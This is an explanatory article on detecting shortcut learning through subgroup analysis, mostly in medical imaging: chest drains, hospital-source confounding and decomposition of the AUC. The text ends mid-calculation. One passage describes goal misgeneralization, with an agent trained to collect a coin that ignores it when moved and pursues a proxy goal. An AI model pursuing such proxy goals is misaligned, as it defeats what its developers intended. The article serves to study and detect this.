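# Using subgroup analysis to detect models that learned the wrong target

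## What it means for a model to learn the wrong target

In machine learning, subgroup analysis means measuring a model's performance separately on groups of test cases that share some property. It is more common to compute one score over all the cases. Algorithmic fairness researchers and medical researchers often use subgroup analysis. A model can score well on average while relying on something that merely accompanies what its developers wanted it to learn, and splitting the test cases suitably may also reveal this before anyone uses the model. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medical imaging.

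### Training cases and held-out cases

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example chest X-rays into those that show a collapsed lung and those that do not. To build one, developers collect cases, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. A large model can achieve this by memorising the training cases, so developers keep some labelled cases out of training and test the finished model on them. Its score across all these held-out cases is the overall score.

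Test cases are usually chosen at random, so that they come from the same distribution as the training cases and a high score is good evidence of how the model will perform on further cases from the same source. But a random split also carries the collection's accidental associations into the test set. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, so will nearly all the cows in a random tenth of it, and a model that detects grass instead of cows will score well.

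*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated category, because it had learned locations. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of additional images from the same source would have distinguished between them. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, a type common in image work, could not have used location in this way.

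Which rule a model learns can also depend on luck. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models repeatedly while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved quite differently on tests designed to probe them. A good held-out score is therefore much weaker evidence of which rule a model learned than one might hope. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that average accuracy stays misleadingly high both when developers choose between models and when they evaluate the final one, because the data for both steps often share the training set's accidental associations.

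The obvious remedy is external validation, which means testing on people from a different location, time period or setting (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, also want test data to match the population the model will serve, but observe that the common practice is to test on a random subset of the training pool.

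External data reveal associations specific to one collection, but they help less with associations that hold nearly everywhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates the difference with birds. A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is an artefact of how the pictures were gathered, and a second collection will probably lack it. But waterbirds do appear on water more often than landbirds, so a model that relies on the background will get most birds right in any ordinary collection and fail on a duck in a field. Larger collections do not solve this problem either. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for such shortcuts.

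### Three ways to end up with the wrong target

The intended target is whatever the developers want the model to detect, predict or pursue. A proxy is something that correlates with the intended target in the training data but is not the target. A shortcut is a proxy that the model has come to rely on. A distinguishing case is one where following the proxy and following the intended target give different answers, such as the duck in the field.

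A classifier can learn to rely on a shortcut. For example, X-rays of collapsed lungs sometimes show a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that the drain is a treatment for the condition, so it would not be there before diagnosis. An agent, which is a model that takes actions and learns from rewards, can learn to pursue a proxy goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The label itself can also measure the wrong thing. Health systems used the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much patients would cost.

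The agent's failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a proxy goal as one that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. They connect the failure to how rarely training includes situations that distinguish the two goals. When such situations are rare, an agent with the wrong goal loses so little reward that it looks nearly optimal. They note that this is structurally very close to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut lies in the goal, so the agent remains competent while pursuing the wrong one.

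A wrong label differs from a shortcut or a proxy goal, where the labels or rewards are correct and a distinguishing case will count against the model if the test set contains one. If the test set treats cost as the right answer, a model that predicts cost perfectly will get a perfect score in every subgroup. Subgroup analysis can help with a wrong label only if someone adds a second, better measurement. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for AI systems generally. It uses "goal misgeneralisation" when a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over incorrectly to new data, and "goal misspecification" when the objective was an imperfect stand-in for the developer's goal from the start.

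Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the developers want the model to predict, so it can't be determined from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the developers of a bird classifier had wanted to classify habitats instead, the background would have been the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Some medical cases are harder because a patient's age may be correlated with a disease in the data and also affect the real risk of having it.

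Definitions of shortcut learning still vary. Geirhos and colleagues, whose paper is the usual starting point for the term, defined shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, define shortcut learning by its cause, as the use of correlations that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition. Other researchers write about spurious correlations, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions.

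### Measuring performance, overall and in subgroups

Most medical classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and their users act on scores above some threshold. Suppose a model scores 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. At a given threshold the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Lung collapsed | Lung not collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
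| Score at or below threshold | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it classifies correctly, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Overall accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a model would reach by calling every lung healthy.

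Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. If the positive case scores higher in 81,000 of them, with no ties, the AUC is 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive case above every negative one gives 1.

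The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing a cancer model's probabilities by 100. The AUC would stay the same, but doctors would now advise even women at extremely high risk against the advanced surgery they need. Checking calibration would reveal this problem. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% probability turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. The journal version of the same work, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists both the AUC and a calibration plot among the essentials to report.

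A subgroup, or stratum, is a set of test cases that share a stated property. In a subgroup analysis, as D'Amour and colleagues describe it, one picks a feature *A* (such as the patient's sex, the type of scanner, or the presence of a drain), groups the test cases by their value of *A*, computes the same measure for each group, and compares the results.

What a performance difference between groups means depends on the measure. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) notes that sensitivity uses only the positive cases and specificity only the negative ones. If two groups differ only in how common the disease is, both measures should be the same in each group, apart from chance, and so should the AUC. Calibration will generally differ, so a calibration gap between an emergency ward and a screening clinic may reflect only how common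 the disease is in each. This reasoning applies to diagnosis, where the disease causes the findings and one can hope that a collapsed lung looks much the same in either place. For prognosis, where present characteristics lead to a later outcome, van Amsterdam shows that the AUC changes with the mix of patients while calibration stays stable.

A confounder is a variable associated with both the input and the label. The standard example is the hospital that took an X-ray. Hospitals leave traces on their images, such as a metal token that technicians place in the corner, and they differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. Here the hospital is the confounder, and the token is a proxy for pneumonia and, if a model relies on it, a shortcut. In causal inference, "confounder" has a narrower meaning, a common cause of two things, but machine-learning papers use it loosely and sometimes as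 a synonym for the shortcut itself.

### Checking for fairness and checking what a model relies on

People split test cases into subgroups either to check that a model serves every group of patients equally well or to find out what the model relies on. These purposes are easy to confuse. The calculation is identical, and D'Amour and colleagues list fairness studies and studies of patient subpopulations side by side as examples of the same kind of test. A gap in performance shows more or less directly that the model serves some groups worse than others, but it is only a clue to what the model relies on.

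Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found a model that performed unequally by age but did not seem to use age as a shortcut. The model classified skin conditions, and its performance at recognising acne differed by up to 53% per decade of life. Age was a plausible shortcut because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model's internal representation held a lot of information about age. The researchers trained many versions of the model, with more age information in some and less in others, and checked whether the inequality changed as well. It did not change systematically (a rank correlation of −0.177, *p* = 0.07). They ran the same test on a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, where patients with and without the condition differed in age by only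 about three years. The inequality in that model did depend on the age information (−0.224, *p* = 0.016), which they took as a sign of shortcut learning.

Those two correlations are fairly close, so the acne result doesn't prove that age played no part. But the case shows that a large gap can exist without good evidence that a shortcut caused it. Brown and colleagues mention other possible causes, including a disease that looks different in some patients and poorer-quality labels or images for one group.

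A model can also rely on a proxy and still look fair. Suppose a collapsed-lung model has learned to detect chest drains, in a hospital where drains are equally common among men and women. Its results could look fair when split by sex. Only a split by drain would reveal the problem, and a fairness check would have no reason to compare patients with and without drains. A fairness check starts from the people whom a model might fail, while a check on reliance starts from a suspected proxy and needs groups in which the proxy is present without the target, or the target without the proxy. Sometimes the same split works for both, as when the suspected proxy is a patient's age or race. Brown and colleagues found this in a model for enlarged hearts, where unfairness rose with the amount of information about race in the model's representation.

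A gap also has different consequences in the two checks. If a model misses more disease in older patients, the gap is a reason to act whatever its cause. If the model relies on drains, the harm may not show in any current patient group, but it will appear when someone uses the model on patients who have no drain yet.

*ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging models, also describes research on shortcuts and research on fairness as largely parallel traditions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. The remaining question is whether developers could detect shortcuts reliably before a model is in use, with only the finished model and a set of labelled test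 cases. The groups for a fairness check are at least easy to name, but to find out what a model relies on, someone must first think of the proxy or find a way to search for it.

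## How an overall score hides a proxy and a split reveals it

### A model that detects only the proxy

Suppose a test set for a collapsed-lung classifier holds 1,000 X-rays, half of them positive (the numbers are again invented). A chest drain is visible in 500, of which 475 are positive and 25 negative. Of the 500 without a drain, 25 are positive and 475 negative. The 25 negatives with a drain might come from patients whose lung has already re-expanded, and the 25 positives without one might come from patients who haven't been treated yet.

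A model that detected drains perfectly and nothing else would give every X-ray with a drain a score of 1 and every other X-ray a score of 0.

| Test cases | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 0.95 |
| 500 with a drain | 95% | 475 of 475 | 0 of 25 | 0.5 |
| 500 without a drain | 95% | 0 of 25 | 475 of 475 | 0.5 |

Accuracy does not reveal the problem even when the cases are split by drain. It is 95% in both halves, which might suggest that drains make no difference to the model. But 95% of the cases in each half have the same label, so a model can reach 95% accuracy by giving the same answer for every case in that half, as this one does. Sensitivity and specificity reveal the problem because each is calculated from cases with only one label. The model finds none of the 25 untreated collapsed lungs and clears none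 of the 25 recovered patients. The AUC within each half also reveals it, because all the cases there have the same score and every pair of a positive and a negative is a tie. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC is 0.5.

A second model might ignore drains and recognise collapsed lungs with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity everywhere. It would match the drain detector on all three overall percentages and on accuracy in each half. It would do worse on the 950 cases where the drain and the label agree, because the drain detector makes no errors there. It would do better only on the 50 cases where they disagree, getting 47 or 48 right while the drain detector gets none. All the evidence against the drain detector is in those 50 cases, so a larger test set helps only if it contains more of them.

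For the same reason, the drain detector shows no gap between men and women if both have the same mix of the four kinds of case. A split by something related to drains can reveal part of the problem. If the emergency department contributed 20 of the 25 untreated positives but only 20 of the 475 treated ones, sensitivity would be 50% there and 99% in the rest of the hospital.

If the test set has no distinguishing cases, no split can reveal the proxy. When every positive has a drain and no negative does, the drain detector and a perfect lung detector give the same answer on every X-ray, so they tie on every performance measure in every subgroup. The same goes for an agent if the coin is at the end of every test level. Real collections have come close to this. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by DeGrave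 and colleagues of COVID-19 detectors whose positive and negative images came from entirely different datasets. The study found that the models were recognising the source. Developers without distinguishing cases have to find some, make some by editing images, or examine the model's internals.

### Splitting the AUC by pairing

The drain detector has an AUC of 0.95 overall but only 0.5 in each half. The overall AUC can be higher than both subgroup AUCs because it also counts pairs in which the positive case comes from one group and the negative case from the other.

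Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the full decomposition:

AUC = Σ<sub>g</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> P(g | positive) × P(h | negative) × AUC(g, h)

Here AUC(g, h) is the chance that a random positive from group g scores higher than a random negative from group h. When g and h are the same group, it is the ordinary AUC within that group. The formula follows from drawing one positive and one negative at random. The positive comes from g with probability P(g | positive) and the negative from h with probability P(h | negative), and the model then ranks them correctly with probability AUC(g, h). Adding up all the pairings gives the overall AUC. For the drain detector the sum looks like this:

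| Positive case | Negative case | Share of pairs | AUC for the pairing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 90.25% | 1 | 0.9025 |
| Drain | Drain | 4.75% | 0.5 | 0.02375 |
| No drain | No drain | 4.75% | 0.5 | 0.02375 |
| No drain | Drain | 0.25% | 0 | 0 |

Going by the drain gives the right answer for nearly all the pairs. The model gets every pair in the bottom row wrong, where both cases are distinguishing cases, but these make up only one pair in 400.

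The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines scores meant to predict whether a language model's attempt at a problem is correct. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its AUC within a problem is exactly 0.5. Its AUC can still be high when easy and hard problems are pooled.

Most real models probably use a proxy alongside some genuine skill, which makes the AUC within each subgroup less informative than it was for the drain detector. Suppose a model can tell collapsed lungs from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.8 in every pairing, and then its scores get a bonus for drains so large that every X-ray with a drain outranks every X-ray without one. The overall AUC rises to about 0.98. Within each half it stays at 0.8, because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change their order. Looking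 only at the two halves would therefore show a decent model with no gap. The reliance on drains shows up in the difference between 0.98 and 0.8, in the bottom pairing (where the AUC falls from 0.8 to 0), and in sensitivity and specificity if the same threshold applies to both halves.

Kallus and Zhou found a milder version of this in a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The model had a 0.604 chance of ranking a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who did, compared with 0.813 when the races were swapped. Judged only by the AUC within each group, the model might seem to serve Black defendants slightly better, since the AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white ones.

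An overall AUC can also be too low. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower it even when the model does well within every group. So a model may still use group membership even if its overall AUC is no higher than its subgroup AUCs.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) provide the best-documented case of the cross-group effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They tested whether networks that read chest X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied no training data, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals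 in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, with no patient in both the training and test sets. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, at 34.2% of X-rays, than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling software also applied a looser standard, counting an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

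The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, but its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on NIH alone, and 0.815 on Indiana. A model that ignored the images and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital reached 0.861 on the combined set.

The decomposition explains these numbers. Zech and colleagues report how many X-rays at each hospital were positive, and from those counts one can work out the share of each pairing:

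| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | AUC, sorting by hospital | AUC, joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | 1 | at least 0.98 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0 | not reported |

The shares are approximate because they come from the full dataset and the test set is a sample of it. They imply an AUC of 0.857 for sorting by hospital, close to the reported 0.861, so they can't be far off.

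The 0.98 can be worked out from the overall 0.931. The two within-hospital pairings contribute about 0.198 of it, leaving 0.733 for the two cross-hospital pairings. Those two make up just under 75% of all pairs, so even if the network ranked all of the rare pairs in the bottom row correctly, it would need to rank about 98% of the pairs in the top row correctly. When it compared two patients from the same hospital, it was right only 73% to 81% of the time.

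One innocent explanation could be that a very ill inpatient at Mount Sinai is simply easier to tell apart from a healthy patient at NIH. The networks trained at one hospital offer a rough check, since their training data contained no differences between hospitals. By the same subtraction, the NIH-trained network got about 80% of the top-row pairs right and the Mount Sinai-trained network about 90%. So part of the advantage was there without any learned association between hospital and pneumonia. Joint training then raised it to 98% or more, with almost no gain inside either hospital (0.805 against 0.802 for the Mount Sinai-trained network, and 0.733 against 0.750 for the NIH-trained one). We would expect that pattern if the extra training data mostly taught the network which hospital had more pneumonia.

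The joint network's 0.931 was probably never a good estimate of how well it could detect pneumonia at any one hospital. Its fall to 0.815 in Indiana, which Zech and colleagues describe as significantly lower external performance, may therefore not mean that the network got worse there. The Indiana test set comes from one hospital network, so it has no Mount Sinai positives to compare with NIH negatives, and 0.815 is about what the joint network scored within Mount Sinai. It is also higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that the single-hospital networks scored in Indiana, though these differences are uncertain because the Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases.

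One way to avoid the inflated number is to calculate the AUC within each hospital and average the results, weighted by each hospital's share of the positive cases. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends this centre-adjusted AUC over a pooled one. For the joint network it is about 0.80. This is a better estimate of diagnostic skill, but like any within-group AUC, it cannot show whether the network adds the same amount to the score of every image from one hospital.

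Zech and colleagues trained another network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal token in the corner of the image helped, but most of the image contained clues to its origin. When they divided images into 49 regions, on average about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

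A network could also identify whether a Mount Sinai image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. So the score of 0.805 within Mount Sinai may be partly due to the model recognising the department. Splitting by hospital controls only for proxies that are constant within a hospital.

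### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The evidence so far is observational, and Mount Sinai and NIH differed in many ways besides how common pneumonia was, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital differed between cohorts. The researchers trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from that cohort and on the Indiana images.

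| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from sorting by hospital (calculated) | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The experiment supports a causal reading because the researchers set the imbalance themselves and kept the other obvious variables fixed. The AUC on the two hospitals rose with the imbalance, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This reversal is the most convincing evidence, since moving the pneumonia cases to NIH should have lowered the score if the networks had done well only because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker.

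The evidence that the shortcut harms performance elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana column is the cleanest comparison because all five networks were tested on the same images. The AUC there was highest for the balanced cohort, but the 95% intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst network (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The researchers tested whether each network did worse in Indiana than on its own two hospitals, but they did not test whether the five Indiana results differed from each other. In the most extreme cohorts, almost every positive example also came from a single hospital. A network trained on so little variety might transfer badly even without a shortcut.

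Later experiments support this. Müller and Berens varied the strength of confounding in their training data, for instance between a patient's sex and fluid around the lungs, and found that how much the models relied on shortcuts depended on how strong the confounding was.

Tsue and colleagues tried the opposite intervention and weakened an existing association. Their cancer model, trained on US and UK mammograms, had an AUC of 0.945 on screening exams from both countries but only 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the UK ones, a pattern they call the AUC paradox. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US exams and in 31.4% of the UK exams, whose collection was enriched with cancers. By the counts in the test set, sorting by country alone would give about 0.88. When they retrained the model with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from each country, its AUC rose to 0.861 on the US exams and 0.918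 on the UK exams, while the pooled AUC fell to 0.920. Anyone choosing between the two models by pooled AUC would have picked the one that did worse in both countries. (The US gain is uncertain, since that test set had only 102 cancers.)

They also measured the cross-country pairings directly. The original model's AUC was 0.367 higher for ranking UK cancers above US non-cancers than for ranking US cancers above UK non-cancers. Retraining cut the difference to 0.092. Pairs of a US cancer and a UK non-cancer make up only about 1.5% of all pairs, so the model's weaker performance on them barely affects the pooled AUC. A smaller difference of the same kind remained between two scanner models, even though their pooled AUC was no higher than the better of their two separate AUCs.

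In *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) studied five collections of recordings from 590 speakers. Between 11% and 52% of the speakers in each collection met the criterion for depression. They derived a formula for the AUC that comes from ranking speakers only by their collection. It needs only the number of positives and negatives in each collection, and here it gives 0.697. They then shuffled the depression labels within each collection. This destroys any real link between voice and depression but leaves each collection's prevalence unchanged, so a model can only learn which collection a speaker comes from. The models still scored an average of 0.060 higher in AUC on a pooled test than on a collection not used in training.

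With the real labels, the difference was 0.206 for WavLM-Base, one of the six speech representations tested. Removing speakers until every collection had the same share of depressed people reduced it to 0.023. Removing about as many speakers without changing the shares left it at 0.209, so the smaller sample did not cause the drop. None of the six representations did better than guessing on unseen collections.

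The formula takes little computation and can be run before anyone trains a model. A high value means that sorting by source would raise a model's overall score, but it doesn't show that a particular model sorts this way. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the value from a model's AUC to find its "real" performance.

### Whether newer models still recognise the source

A network can identify which public dataset a chest X-ray came from, even after the images are standardized. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public datasets, gave them the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where markers usually are. A network still identified the right dataset 99.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 98.96% with everything but the lungs, heart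 and nearby vessels blanked out, and about 88.6% with only outlines of the organs. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also reached near-perfect accuracy on these datasets, using only X-rays taken from one angle.

These datasets differ in image processing as well as origin, so such results may overstate how easily a model can recognise a hospital. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) looked at differences within a single collection. They tested 18 public foundation models, which are large networks trained once and then reused for many tasks. Such a model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simple classifier used the embeddings to identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with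 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. Its accuracy for the institution, out of 37, was 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for guessing the most common. The 46.6% is far below the 99% that classifiers reach when identifying which dataset an X-ray came from.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) largely rules out the possibility that a classifier recognises the source of a blood-cell image only by noticing which diseases are common there. From the embeddings, a classifier could identify which of four scanners had made an image with 99.7% accuracy on average, and with 99.0% accuracy when all the cells were of a single type.

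None of this shows that a diagnostic model uses the information it could recognise. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) runs the same kind of classifier on brain scans, with an untrained network and the raw image as controls. As the title indicates, site information is available before the model has learned anything, so finding it in an embedding is weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

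A mammography study illustrates the difference between recognising an image's source and relying on it. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on embeddings from a mammography model to detect abnormal exams. All the normal exams came from a Canadian screening programme, and the researchers added abnormal cases from two other datasets. Every image from outside the programme was therefore positive, so the classifier could identify those cases by their source alone. With the added cases, the AUC on the original screening test set fell from 0.737 to 0.620. To explain the drop, the researchers tested whether the same kind of embeddings revealed an image's source, and they could separate the three datasets almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.9998). They suggest that the added cases had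 pushed the classifier towards detecting the source.

Their other results don't fit that explanation well. One test set also included abnormal cases from the outside datasets. A classifier that sorted by source would have ranked nearly all of those cases above the normal Canadian exams, so its AUC should have been very high, but the measured AUC was 0.648. The added data clearly hurt the classifier, though perhaps not by teaching it to recognise where the images came from.

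## Choosing subgroups by clinical finding, treatment and image artefact

Splitting a test set by hospital is easy because someone usually knows where each image came from, but few datasets record whether a chest drain is visible or how subtle a fracture is. To split by these features, someone has to think of them first and then label the images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of doing this by hand, and a 2020 conference version with the same title (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues) expands the work. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unlabelled subgroups that affect a model's performance.

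### Listing subgroups in advance

In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups that matter before looking at the model's results, then labels the test cases by subgroup. For hip fractures, the subgroups might be based on where the bone broke and how far the pieces have moved apart. A professional body could agree on a standard list so that every developer reports the same subgroups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied this method to a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its overall AUC was 0.994. A radiologist had labelled the fractures by location and by appearance, and some of the resulting subgroups were:

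| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Cervical (neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Pertrochanteric (just below the neck) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Subtrochanteric (further down) | 29 | 0.957 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 0.983 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

The model missed about 9% of cervical fractures and 10% of subtle ones, compared with 2% overall, and both differences were statistically significant. Comparing AUCs would not have revealed them, because the subgroup AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall one. (The counts and sensitivities don't quite fit together. No whole number of fractures out of 29 gives 0.957, for example, so they may come from different sets of images.)

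These results don't suggest that the model relied on a proxy, although a different hip-fracture model used hospital variables. Cervical fractures were uncommon in the data, and subtle ones were uncommon and hard to see. Rarity can't fully explain the missed fractures, since subtrochanteric fractures were rarer than either and the model found a larger share of them.

An experiment with everyday photographs gives more direct evidence that models do worse on subgroups that are rare in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network to recognise broad categories such as marine mammals, then removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data and trained it again. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. To check how much subgroups differ by chance, they also shuffled the subgroup labels within each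 category. Performance varied 66% less between the shuffled subgroups than between the real ones.

Poor labels can also produce a performance gap between subgroups. A model that classified bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.98 for implanted metal but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The dataset's labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2022) suggests that many of the radiologists who labelled the images took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

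The main weakness of schema completion is that it misses subgroups the expert does not think of. An expert listing types of collapsed lung might cover size and cause but leave out chest drains, because a drain is a treatment. Lists also go out of date when new treatments leave new marks on images, and labelling every plausible subgroup can take too long.

### Reading the model's errors

In error auditing, an expert reviews the cases that the model got wrong and looks for a feature they share. The expert then labels that feature across the test set so that the team can compare the model's performance with and without it. This step is necessary because a feature that is common among the errors may be common throughout the test set.

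Auditing a model's errors takes less labour than schema completion, since only suspicious features need labels, and it can reveal features that nobody would have listed. But it depends on what the expert notices. If a model misses all five patients who have some rare feature, the expert may not spot the pattern among hundreds of other errors. An audit also needs test cases in which the proxy and the target differ, because otherwise relying on the proxy causes no errors.

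### The chest-drain case

The best-known example of error auditing concerns the NIH chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues also used. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, first checked the labels against samples of the images. She found that 80% of the positive cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had a chest drain. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the drain had worked. She asked what a model could learn from such labels other than the appearance of chest drains.

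Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then audited a publicly available copy of a well-known chest X-ray network that had been trained on this collection. The radiologist reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and found that collapsed lungs without drains were unusually common among the false negatives. The radiologist labelled the test set for drains, and the team calculated an AUC of 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

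The pattern was probably easy to see. At a threshold where the model correctly cleared half of the negatives, it missed 1% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 15% of those without. Even if only a third of the collapsed lungs had no drain, they would account for nearly 90% of the misses. But the same radiologist had written about the drains before the audit, so the case is better evidence that an audit can confirm a suspicion than that it can uncover a proxy nobody has thought of.

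The gap matters because the model performed worst on undiagnosed patients, for whom a tool for detecting collapsed lungs is most useful. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and faces little further danger from the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a regulator who saw only the overall result could easily have approved such a model.

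### A mismatch in the published figures

The conference version puts the share of collapsed lungs with a drain at 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the three AUCs. Suppose the researchers compared both subgroups with the same negatives. The overall AUC would then be the average of the subgroup AUCs, weighted by each subgroup's share of the positives:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906

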